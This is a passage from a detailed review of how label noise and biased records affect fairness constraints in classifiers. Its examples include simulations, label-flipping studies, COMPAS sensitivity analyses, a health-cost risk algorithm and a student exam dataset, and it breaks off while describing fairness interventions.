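Blum and Stangl proved that a constraint can restore the classifier that correct data would have produced, but their proof assumes unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* tests the result on simulated samples of limited size. A fifth of the simulated people belong to a minority group, and each person has three numerical features. Each label starts as the best classifier's answer. The simulation then reverses 40% of the labels in each group at random, to represent outcomes that the features can't predict, so even the best classifier is right only 60% of the time.

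The first simulation deletes some of the minority's positives from the training data rather than changing any labels. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with and without an equalised odds constraint. It repeats the whole procedure 50 times. "Agreement" is the share of test cases in which the constrained model and the best classifier give the same answer, averaged over all levels of deletion.

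| Training examples | Agreement | Comparison with the unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | Unconstrained model often closer to the best classifier when few or moderately many positives are missing |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | Unconstrained model closer when at most 20% of the minority's positives are missing |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | Constrained model closer at almost every level |

The model has only seven parameters, and more complex models would generally need more data. In a sample of 300 people, 60 belong to the minority, and about 30 of them have positive labels. If the simulation deletes 90% of those 30, the minority's measured true positive rate depends on about three people. In that setting, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 64% of the minority.

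However, agreement is a strict test. At all three sample sizes, the constrained model was more accurate on the test data than the unconstrained one and had a smaller equalised odds gap. So in this simulation, a constraint reduced unfairness even when there was too little data for the full recovery guaranteed by the theorem.

Unequal groups caused more serious failures. When the best classifier accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and 40% of the minority's positives were missing, the constrained model agreed with it on just 42% of the minority, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. This happened because equalised odds rules out the best classifier even when no data is missing. That classifier's true positive rate is 86% in the majority and 60% in the minority.

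The second test kept the noise in the majority's training labels at 40% and varied the minority's from 0 to 45%. The further apart the two rates were, the less often the constrained model agreed with the best classifier in the minority group. The best classifier satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels only when the noise rates match.

This has the strange consequence that cleaner labels can mean worse decisions. Suppose the minority's training labels contain no noise at all and the tolerance is zero. Nothing can raise the majority's measured true positive rate above 60% without also raising its false positive rate above 40%. The most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint therefore brings the minority down to 60% and 40% too, and gives 40% of its members a different answer from the best classifier's. (The algorithm in the simulation gave accuracy and parity equal weight instead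 of enforcing exact parity, so its losses need not be this large.)

Unconstrained training should work despite this kind of noise, because random flips below 50% leave the best classifier unchanged, as in the lender example. The plots for this test show only the constrained model, so the conclusion that it did worse than an unconstrained one is based on theory. The test also doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl's result for flipped labels, which concerns equal opportunity and errors in only one direction.

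The simulation also included post-processing, with separate cutoffs for each group. The results were very similar when the theorem's assumptions held. When base rates differed, post-processing agreed with the best classifier less often, because it enforces parity exactly, without allowing a small violation to improve accuracy. With 300 examples and most positives deleted, it sometimes could not run because the original model made the same prediction for everyone in a group.

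### What flipped labels do to unconstrained models

Ceccon and colleagues tested only unconstrained models, so their results show how much unfairness a constraint would have to correct. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and repeated each experiment ten times. Their datasets include census data on employment (Folktables), crime rates in US communities, chest X-rays, and photographs of skin conditions. The table gives the equal opportunity gap on the untouched test labels, in percentage points.

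| Dataset and grouping | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German, age | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 0.79 |
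| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 0.89 |

The last column measures how well a separate model can predict a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap grew most where the features revealed the group well. None of the models for tabular data received the group as an input, but when other features reveal it, a model can learn that positive labels are rarer in that group and lower its predictions for that group alone, almost as if it had been given the group. In Folktables, COMPAS and German, where the features reveal less, the wrong labels lowered the true positive rates of both groups, so the gap grew less. The small gaps in COMPAS therefore don't show that the wrong labels did little harm to the model.

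Theory also explains why the gap hardly grows between 80% and 100%. A model that can identify the group accepts a member only if that person's chance of being recorded as positive exceeds 50%. When more than half of the group's positives are flipped, even someone who is certain to be positive has less than a 50% chance of being recorded as positive, so a model that accurately predicts the recorded labels rejects the whole group.

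To confirm the role of these revealing features, Ceccon and colleagues removed them one by one from the Adult and Folktables data. The same share of flipped labels then produced a smaller gap, especially in Adult, where the features had revealed the group best.

The added errors are all positives mislabeled as negatives, so they don't distort the measured true positive rate. An equal opportunity constraint would therefore constrain the right quantity in these experiments, unless all the group's positives have been flipped, in which case the rate can't be measured.

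Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether a group with unreliable labels should be left out of the training data. With no flipped labels, leaving out the disadvantaged group usually made little difference, though removing all women from Adult raised the gap from 8 points to 21, as much as flipping 20% of women's positive labels did. With 20% of positives flipped, in six of the eight cases (all but COMPAS and the chest X-rays), leaving out the disadvantaged group gave a smaller gap than including it. They conclude that omitting the group can be preferable under weak label bias.

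The evidence for this is weak. In five of the six cases, the improvement was no larger than one standard deviation. In the sixth, the Adult dataset grouped by marital status, leaving the group out reduced the gap by 13 points, with a standard deviation of 6. But it also reduced the gap by 7 points when no labels were flipped, so label errors account for only part of the benefit. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the results to justify neglecting disadvantaged groups, and they recommend saving scarce, carefully labeled data on such groups for evaluation.

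Ceccon and colleagues also propose a "data bias profile", a short set of measurements that a developer can compute without clean labels. One measurement, meant to detect label bias, compares how well a model separates recorded positives from recorded negatives in each group, because random errors should make a group's labels harder to predict. When the researchers flipped more labels, this measurement rose in nearly every dataset, though barely in COMPAS. It would also rise if a group's true outcomes were simply harder to predict, and the researchers accept that the data alone may not distinguish the two.

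### Constrained and unconstrained classifiers side by side

In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) compared nine fairness methods with plain logistic regression on four real datasets and one synthetic one. They flipped between 0 and 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and, separately, deleted some of its members. Their main measure was the average of the gaps in the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Many of the fairness methods became less fair and less accurate as the errors increased. Plain logistic regression stayed relatively stable and was often fairer than many of them.

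According to their abstract, logistic regression trained on correct data can outperform most fairness methods trained on biased data. This shows the value of correct data, but a developer who has only biased data can't choose that option. Some of the methods were also less fair than logistic regression before the researchers added any errors. The researchers attribute this to how the data were prepared, so label noise is not the only reason such methods fail.

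Three methods stayed stable throughout: the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues; *reweighing*, which weights the training examples so that recorded labels no longer depend on group; and an adaptive version of reweighing. This fits the theory reasonably well, because the flipped labels were all missed positives, and Blum and Stangl proved that both constraints and a similar form of reweighting can help with that kind of error. But stability means only that a method's results change little as errors increase, so a stable method can still be very unfair.

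Sharma and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why reweighing is stable. Their theorems cover people missing from the data, not flipped labels, and are too loose to guarantee much in practice. The final bound on the error depends on how much the combinations of group and label differ in size. For Adult, the bound is more than 30,000 times the error of the best classifier.

A variant of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm that returns a single classifier instead of a random mixture was very unstable. *A Sandbox Tool* used this type of algorithm for its constrained models, so some failures in its simulations may come from the algorithm rather than the constraint.

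Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) make the clearest claim that a fairness constraint can make a classifier less fair, in *Fair Classification with Instance-dependent Label Noise*. They flipped 30% or 40% of the labels in the Adult dataset, either at the same rate for everyone or at rates that varied with people's features. They then trained one classifier without a constraint and one with a constraint meant to bring men's and women's acceptance rates closer. Their fairness score is the lower acceptance rate as a percentage of the higher one, so 100 means demographic parity.

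| Added noise | Fairness, unconstrained | Fairness, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all, 30% | 28.9 | 28.4 | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Same rate for all, 40% | 32.0 | 31.4 | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Feature-dependent, 30% | 25.9 | 24.2 | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| Feature-dependent, 40% | 26.4 | 25.1 | 82.8% | 79.9% |

The constrained classifier was less fair in all four settings, but only by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The scores of both classifiers had standard deviations of 4 to 10 points over five trials, so chance could easily explain the differences. The constrained classifier was also about 3 points less accurate, which is a much clearer difference.

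It is also doubtful that label noise caused the result. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so the algorithm can detect a violation even when labels are wrong. A working constraint would have pushed the fairness scores towards 100, but they stayed below 36, the score a perfect classifier would get given the share of each sex that earns more than $50,000. The method limits the statistical association between group and the model's score rather than the difference in acceptance rates, and it allows some slack. Either feature could have left the acceptance rates far apart. The comparison includes no run on clean labels, which would have shown whether the constraint worked without noise.

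The next table collects these comparisons. The two rows for Wang and colleagues are for different constraints, and the unconstrained figure in the second row comes from the case study.

| Experiment | Added errors | Fairness measure | How often the constrained model was less fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, equal TPRs | 30% of women's labels | TPR gap | 0 of 1 (gap fell from 4.7 to 1.8 points) |
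| Wang and colleagues, equalised odds | 30% of women's labels | Larger of the TPR and FPR gaps | 1 of 1 (by 0.7 points) |
| Wu and colleagues | 30% or 40% of all labels | Ratio of acceptance rates | 4 of 4 (by 0.5 to 1.8 points) |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0 to 90% of one group's positives | Average of two error-rate gaps | Often for some methods; no count given |
| *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* | Missing positives, no added label errors | Equalised odds gap | 0 of 3 sample sizes |

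The counts alone overstate the evidence against constraints, because all five cases in which the constrained model was less fair come from Adult, and each difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger. None of these comparisons shows the large true gaps that the proofs of harm predict, such as the 20-point gap in the lender example.

These experiments are weak evidence against the proofs, because few of them recreate the proofs' conditions. A large true gap requires false positives in one group's recorded labels, a decision rule that uses group membership, and a constraint that depends on labels. Sharma and colleagues added only missed positives, for which the theory is more favourable, and Wu and colleagues used a constraint that didn't depend on labels. A direct test would train both kinds of classifier on the same data, vary the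 direction of the errors, and report the true gap for each classifier.

### Limits of artificial errors

Experiments of this kind show what happens if labels are wrong in a particular way, but not how often real records are wrong in that way. Wang and colleagues explain that they added noise artificially because real datasets with known errors are hard to obtain. They chose the flip rates themselves, and rates of 55% and 35% may be far from those in any real records.

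Most of the experiments also flip labels at random among people with the same group and true label, but real errors often depend on a person's features. Wu and colleagues included feature-dependent noise, and both of their classifiers had lower fairness scores under it than under random noise of the same overall rate. But they too had to invent the pattern of errors, and a different pattern might have had a different effect.

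The untouched labels may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.4% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. If a dataset already misses 20% of one group's positives and a researcher flips 20% of the rest, the training data miss 36% of that group's true positives, not the 20% the researcher intended. The test labels still miss 20%, so the gap reported as "true" is also calculated from wrong labels. For this reason, *A Sandbox Tool* recommends using simulated data unless the researcher understands the errors already in a real dataset. The problem is especially serious for COMPAS, because these experiments treat records of rearrest as the true labels.

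## Criminal justice records, where the true outcome is never seen

Unlike in experiments where researchers flip labels on purpose, nobody knows which labels in real arrest records are wrong, because no dataset lists the crimes that went undetected. Researchers who study these records instead take a published fairness finding and ask how many errors would overturn it. How much the answer matters depends on how many errors of each kind the records plausibly contain.

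### What an arrest record misses

Drug arrests depend heavily on where police look. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used a US survey in which people report their own offences and arrests. Among men who reported drug offences or driving under the influence, arrest was more common for Black and Hispanic men than for white men. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) also found large disparities for marijuana. These disparities shrank when the comparison used days on which people bought the drug in public, which Black respondents reported doing more often. The chance of arrest therefore seems to depend partly on how visible an offence is, which makes the label noise feature-dependent.

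Arrests for violent crime are considered a more reliable measure of offending, because police have less discretion over them and the racial make-up of the people arrested roughly matches what victims report. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato and colleagues examined this view using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim.

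| Offence | Share leading to arrest, white offenders | Share leading to arrest, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested white offenders more often in every category, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the difference comes from geography. In Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults in Memphis led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Within each area, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. A tool trained on rearrests from both cities would tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending in Memphis.

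These figures leave out crimes that the police never heard about. US victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) combines police records with a survey of victims and finds that the likelihood of arrest is significantly lower when unreported crimes are included.

A person's flip rate depends on how many crimes they commit as well as on the chance of arrest for each one. If each robbery carries an independent 19% chance of arrest, 81% of people who commit one robbery will have no arrest on record, compared with only 35% of those who commit five. The reoffenders missing from the record may therefore be mostly people who offend occasionally.

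The errors in the label also depend on which record is used. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons. Its label is positive if a person returns to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. This label should have fewer false positives than rearrest, because most arrests that end in acquittal don't count. But it misses anyone whose new crime leads to a fine or probation.

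### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over a risk tool began in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It compared COMPAS scores with rearrests over two years for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, counting any score above 4 out of 10 as high. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had high scores. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low scores. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Critics, including the tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable in both groups, since 63% of high-scoring Black defendants and 59% of high-scoring white defendants were rearrested. Other researchers then proved that an imperfect tool cannot have both equal reliability and equal error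 rates when the groups' rearrest rates differ, as they did here, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Both sides of the COMPAS debate measured fairness against rearrest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. The data can't test this claim directly, because reoffending itself is not observed, but they do rule out some possibilities.

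### Hidden recidivists

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato and colleagues call people who reoffend without a new arrest "hidden recidivists". To keep the analysis simple, they make two assumptions that they describe as implausible in practice:

- Nobody has a false arrest on record, so the noise is one-sided.
- The records of Black defendants are correct, so all hidden recidivists are white.

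The analysis makes no assumption about which white defendants reoffended without being arrested. The chance of escaping arrest may depend on any feature, so the mixing formulas for random errors do not apply.

The method is a *sensitivity analysis*, an idea borrowed from research on cause and effect. There, researchers report how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to cancel their result. Here, the quantity that varies is the hidden share, h, which is the number of hidden recidivists divided by the number of all white defendants. For each value of h, the method finds the lowest and highest true rates that fit the record. With ρ for the recorded base rate and q for the share of the group with high scores, the bounds are

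[(1 − ρ)·FPR − h] / (1 − ρ − h) ≤ true FPR ≤ (1 − ρ)·FPR / (1 − ρ − h)

ρ·FNR / (ρ + h) ≤ true FNR ≤ (ρ·FNR + h) / (ρ + h)

PPV ≤ true PPV ≤ PPV + h/q

FNR is the false negative rate, or one minus the true positive rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of high-scoring people who reoffend. FPR, FNR and PPV are measured rates unless preceded by "true". The bounds are sharp: some arrangement of hidden recidivists reaches each limit, as long as each score category contains at least as many people with no new arrest as there are hidden recidivists.

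If the hidden share is 12%, both groups have the same true rate of reoffending, 51%. That is 294 of ProPublica's 2,454 white defendants, or 23% of all white reoffenders. The next table applies the bounds to ProPublica's counts and adds the case of random errors.

| Hidden recidivists among white defendants | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| 294, all with low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
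| 294, a random sample of white reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| 294, all with high scores | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| *Black defendants, for comparison* | 45% | 28% | 63% |

If unequal error rates were only a by-product of unequal base rates, making the base rates equal should allow them to disappear. They do not disappear under any arrangement. The false positive rate for white defendants is at most 29%, well below the 45% for Black defendants, and their false negative rate is at least 37%, well above 28%. (One remark in the paper implies that every measure could match under some arrangement, but on these counts only the PPV can.)

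Most arrangements widen at least one of the two gaps, and none narrows both. The outcome depends on how many of the hidden recidivists had high scores:

| Hidden recidivists with high scores | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23% | Narrows | Widens |
| 23% to 52% | Widens | Widens |
| Over 52% | Widens | Narrows |

Correcting the record for white defendants moves hidden recidivists out of the group counted as non-reoffenders, 23% of whom had high scores. If more than 23% of the hidden recidivists had high scores, removing them lowers the false positive rate for white defendants, which was already the lower of the two groups' rates. The false negative rate falls only if more than 52% of the hidden recidivists had high scores, since 52% of the recorded recidivists did.

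The middle row is a plausible guess, because occasional offenders who escape arrest probably score lower than reoffenders whom police catch but higher than people who don't reoffend. The difference in PPV would also grow and change direction. If more than 11% of the hidden recidivists had high scores, white defendants with high scores would be the more likely to reoffend.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset also included reoffenders whom a cutoff on screening dates should have removed. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, but it affects the positive predictive value and could change the hidden share needed to equalise the base rates.

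### How few errors change a calibration result

The defence of COMPAS relied partly on calibration, which in this debate means group sufficiency, or equal rearrest rates across groups at each score. Fogliato and colleagues tested how easily the finding that COMPAS was calibrated could be overturned by people who reoffended but were not rearrested.

The first test fits a regression that predicts rearrest from score and race. The tool passes if race is not a significant predictor once the score is included. COMPAS passes on the recorded labels. At a hidden share of 4%, it fails under some arrangements of the hidden recidivists, and at about 7% it fails under all of them.

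The second test compares the groups' rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS fails this test if there are 20 hidden recidivists, fewer than 1% of white defendants, and all of them have a score of 8, where the recorded difference was already largest. If at most about 10% of the recidivists at any level can be hidden, 30 hidden recidivists, spread over levels 6 to 8, are needed for COMPAS to fail.

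The figure of 20 is a worst case and does not show that COMPAS is probably miscalibrated. Both figures also depend on sample size, because a significance test detects smaller differences in larger samples. A hidden share of 7% is more informative because it needs no special arrangement and is well below the 12% that would equalise offence rates.

Label errors can also explain apparent bias. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing reported that its risk tool appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. Fogliato and colleagues didn't have that tool, so they built a similar one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It showed the same pattern, with white offenders rearrested less often than Black offenders who had the same score.

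The data for this test covered 31,607 white offenders, of whom 13,552 had a recorded reoffence. The score would pass the test if the record had missed just 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, provided that 879 of them were in the top five score levels. In the regression test, a hidden share of 3% could be enough for the score to pass, while one above 13% could mean that the score underestimates the risk of white offenders.

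A developer who corrected the score to match the arrest records would lower white offenders' scores relative to Black offenders'. If the apparent bias came only from missed arrests, this correction would miscalibrate a calibrated score and increase the difference in how the two groups are treated.

### The price of assuming so little

Because the method allows any arrangement of errors, its bounds are often too wide to be useful. This happens with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the recorded labels, COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 in both groups. With a hidden share of 5%, the true AUC for white defendants lies between 0.63 and 0.76. With a hidden share of 12%, it lies between 0.51 and 0.84, so the tool could be almost useless or quite good.

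The extreme cases are also unlikely. The paper's supplement simulates records in which the chance of arrest rises or falls with a person's risk of reoffending. In these simulations, the hidden recidivists usually spread across the whole range of scores and never all fall in the high-risk half. Fogliato and colleagues accept that their worst cases are probably too pessimistic, but note that arrest data alone cannot rule them out.

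One alternative is to assume that label errors are random within each group and estimate the flip rates from the data. The supplement reports such estimates for COMPAS from two standard estimators, each used with four kinds of model. For white defendants, one estimator gives flip rates of 12% to 18% and the other gives 54% to 55%. For Black defendants, the ranges are 7% to 12% and 42% to 44%. The first estimator assumes that some people are certain to reoffend, and the second assumes that features determine exactly who will. Neither assumption is realistic, and the gap between the estimates shows how much they depend on assumptions that nobody can check.

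In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) built software that calculates such bounds automatically. They used it to reproduce the COMPAS bounds and to show how much these tighten if errors are assumed not to depend on features. They warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind gives false security, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

They also applied the software to classifiers trained under various fairness constraints on 14 datasets. Demographic parity was the least sensitive measure and equal predictive value the most. On the Adult census data, they took a classifier trained for equalised odds and allowed 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing. The upper bound on the true gap reached the highest possible value. This is also a worst case, but it means a good measured result provides no guarantee without further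 knowledge of the errors.

### Two fairness algorithms on the COMPAS data

The supplement by Fogliato and colleagues also bears on whether a constraint does more harm than good. They compared four classifiers, each of which labeled about 30% of defendants high-risk:

- a classifier trained under an approximate equal opportunity constraint
- a logistic regression adjusted afterwards by the method of Hardt and colleagues
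- the same kind of regression with no constraint
- COMPAS itself, with a higher cutoff than ProPublica's

The two unconstrained classifiers could not have equal error rates across groups under any arrangement of hidden recidivists, even at a hidden share of 20%. For the two constrained classifiers, equal error rates became possible when the hidden share exceeded 8%. At 12%, the classifier trained under the constraint came close to equality on all the measures if a third of the hidden recidivists had high-risk labels. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the two fairness methods perform better under label noise.

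The bounds allow a true gap of zero but don't prove it. The comparison is still informative, because the same range of errors ruled out a zero gap for the classifiers without a constraint. The result also fits the earlier proofs that equal opportunity can help when the record's only errors are missed positives. The supplement did not test false arrests.

### Objections to the two assumptions

The first assumption, that no recorded reoffence is false, is not exactly true. Police sometimes arrest the wrong person. Errors in matching records can also attribute someone else's arrest to a defendant. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases.

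Fawkes and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that every reoffender has a record and all errors are false convictions. They consider this less realistic for COMPAS, but found that it changes the bounds considerably.

Reversing the earlier calculation shows what this could mean for the dispute. If white defendants' records are correct and 12% of Black defendants (444 people) have a false record of reoffending, both groups have a base rate of 39%. The actual false positive rate for Black defendants would then be between 36% and 56%, and their false negative rate between 6% and 37%. The rates for white defendants are 23% and 48%, so neither gap can close, and again at most one can narrow. Both widen if between 45% and 72% of the people with false records had high scores. The main conclusion about COMPAS therefore holds even if the errors run in the opposite direction.

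The second assumption, that Black defendants' records are correct, is harder to defend. Fogliato and colleagues suggest interpreting the hidden share as the *extra* hidden recidivism among white defendants. They also point out that the bounds on each group's rates depend only on that group's errors, so the formulas apply to both groups. But the gap between the groups depends on the errors in both, and they acknowledge in the supplement that when both groups have errors, even the direction of the true gap is uncertain unless one limits the errors in each.

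For example, suppose the hidden share is 20% among white defendants and 8% among Black defendants. The extra share is still 12 points, and 59% of each group reoffends. If all the white hidden recidivists had low scores and all the Black ones had high scores, the true false positive rates would be 35% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants. The disparity in false positive rates could then vanish, which was impossible when only white defendants' records had errors. This arrangement is extreme, but it shows that assuming errors only in white defendants' records can change the conclusion.

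The evidence on violent crime raises another doubt. If police miss Black offenders more often for assault and robbery, the extra hidden recidivists for those crimes are Black, not white. The two patterns may partly cancel out in a general measure such as any rearrest, depending on the local mix of crimes and policing.

### When the same errors enter the criminal history

Risk tools also use arrests as an input, usually by counting a person's previous arrests. If the chance of arrest depends on race, giving people with the same record the same score does not make a tool fair, though this is a common defence of these tools. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes how evaluators in the United Kingdom declare rearrest tools objective because any two people of the same age, gender and arrest record receive the same prediction. The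 paper adds that racial bias in arrests is very hard to measure and varies with the type of crime and the location.

Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate its size for four tools in current use. They took 10,000 people from the criminal records of Harris County, Texas, calculated their scores, and compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records. They then used national surveys to estimate how many crimes had gone undetected in each group, assigned these crimes at random to people in that group, and repeated the comparison for people with similar total numbers of crimes. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, as a percentage of each tool's range.

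| Tool | Similar arrests | Similar estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 (United Kingdom) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The increase persisted under different assumptions about who had committed the undetected crimes. The weak point is that the analysis applies national arrest rates to a single county, although the Tennessee figures show how much such rates vary between places. When Zilka and colleagues assumed that the chance of arrest for Black people was two to five times as high as estimated, the differences increased further. They did not test lower rates, arguing that these would not increase the harm.

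*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a feature to a risk assessment tool can improve its predictions of rearrest but worsen its predictions of reoffending. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to reoffend, but more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as a feature will therefore raise this person's score when it should lower it.

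More generally, they prove that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true label if, among people who are alike on all other features, it correlates positively with the recorded label and negatively with the true one, or the reverse. This version of the theorem assumes that the model's prediction is linear in that feature. If the recorded label differs from the true one only by independent random noise, extra information does no harm.

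Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county to compare a model based on age and past arrests with one that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had to simulate true reoffending. The simpler model predicted reoffending better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. The larger model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer can calculate a feature's correlation with rearrest from the county's data, but has to assume the sign of its correlation with reoffending.

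## Data that hold both a better and a worse label

A few datasets hold two labels for the same cases, one clearly more accurate than the other. Researchers can train a classifier on the worse label, as a developer would have to, and check it against the better one. Arrest records alone don't allow this check, because nobody can list the reoffenders missing from them. A gap between groups computed from the better label approximates the true gap. The errors in the worse label are real mistakes by institutions, people or software, whereas researchers who flip labels themselves have to invent the pattern of errors.

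### Health costs as a measure of illness

Health systems in the United States use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such commercial product, which affected millions of patients. The product predicted what each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. The researchers also had direct evidence of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions, which is a better label than cost.

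According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program automatically selected patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above. It flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, who could be enrolled depending on their doctor's view.

The scores looked fair when judged on cost, because they predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, but not when judged on illness. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and they had to be sicker to reach the same score.

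This is a failure of group sufficiency. A developer who enforced sufficiency with costs as the label would have found little to correct, so the constraint would have left the disparity in place.

Obermeyer and colleagues used two methods to estimate what a fairer program would look like. First, starting from the existing scores, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until no such swap remained. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Second, they trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second comparison is a better guide to what a new label can achieve, because the swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only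 predict.

According to Omar's *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on health systems to ensure that underserved patients received effective care. That defence is compatible with the finding, since an algorithm can predict cost accurately and illness badly. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. It reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

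Later work has used the case to study how developers should choose labels and features. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure meant to identify the least biased of several available labels, and reports that the measure works with 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model finds.

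### Exam results and strangers' guesses

The health-care study compared labels but did not compare fairness methods. Lenders and Calders built a dataset for testing such methods and published it with *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023). They started from public records of 856 secondary school students, half of them girls. The better label, taken from these records, is whether each student passed an exam. For the worse label, they asked volunteers who had never met the students to predict their results.

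*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes how each volunteer saw eight student profiles containing facts such as study time and alcohol consumption, ranked the students and guessed their grades. Some volunteers first saw information suggesting that boys do worse at school, which was meant to trigger stereotypes. In a pilot study, volunteers guessed lower grades for some profiles when the student had a boy's name.

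To turn the rankings into labels, Lenders marked the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest as passing. The other four kept their real results, so the biased label is only partly guesswork. The guessed grades alone would make a much worse label, because volunteers predicted a pass for 88% of the girls who passed and 84% of the girls who failed. The table gives the error rates for the label based on rankings.

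| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Labeled as passing | 76% | 58% |
| Passed but labeled as failing (e⁺) | 15% | 30% |
| Failed but labeled as passing (e⁻) | 25% | 9% |

The biased label increases the difference between girls and boys from 3.5 points to 18. Of its 112 errors for boys, 105 are missed passes, and the true pass rates of girls and boys are similar. In theory, these conditions favour a fairness constraint. A perfect classifier would come close to demographic parity, and its true positive rates, measured on the biased label, would differ by only 2.4 points.

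The errors also depend on features such as study time. Students who studied for less than two hours make up 32% of the dataset but 59% of those who passed but were labeled as failing. About two thirds of these students who studied little are boys, so some of the apparent bias against boys may be a bias against habits that are more common among boys.

### Whether fairness still costs accuracy

Lenders trained classifiers on the biased label, with and without four fairness methods, and scored them on both labels. Two of the methods, including the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, aimed for demographic parity during training. The other two corrected the labels before training. "Massaging" changes borderline labels until the groups have equal pass rates, and "situation testing" looks for people with worse labels than similar members of the other group.

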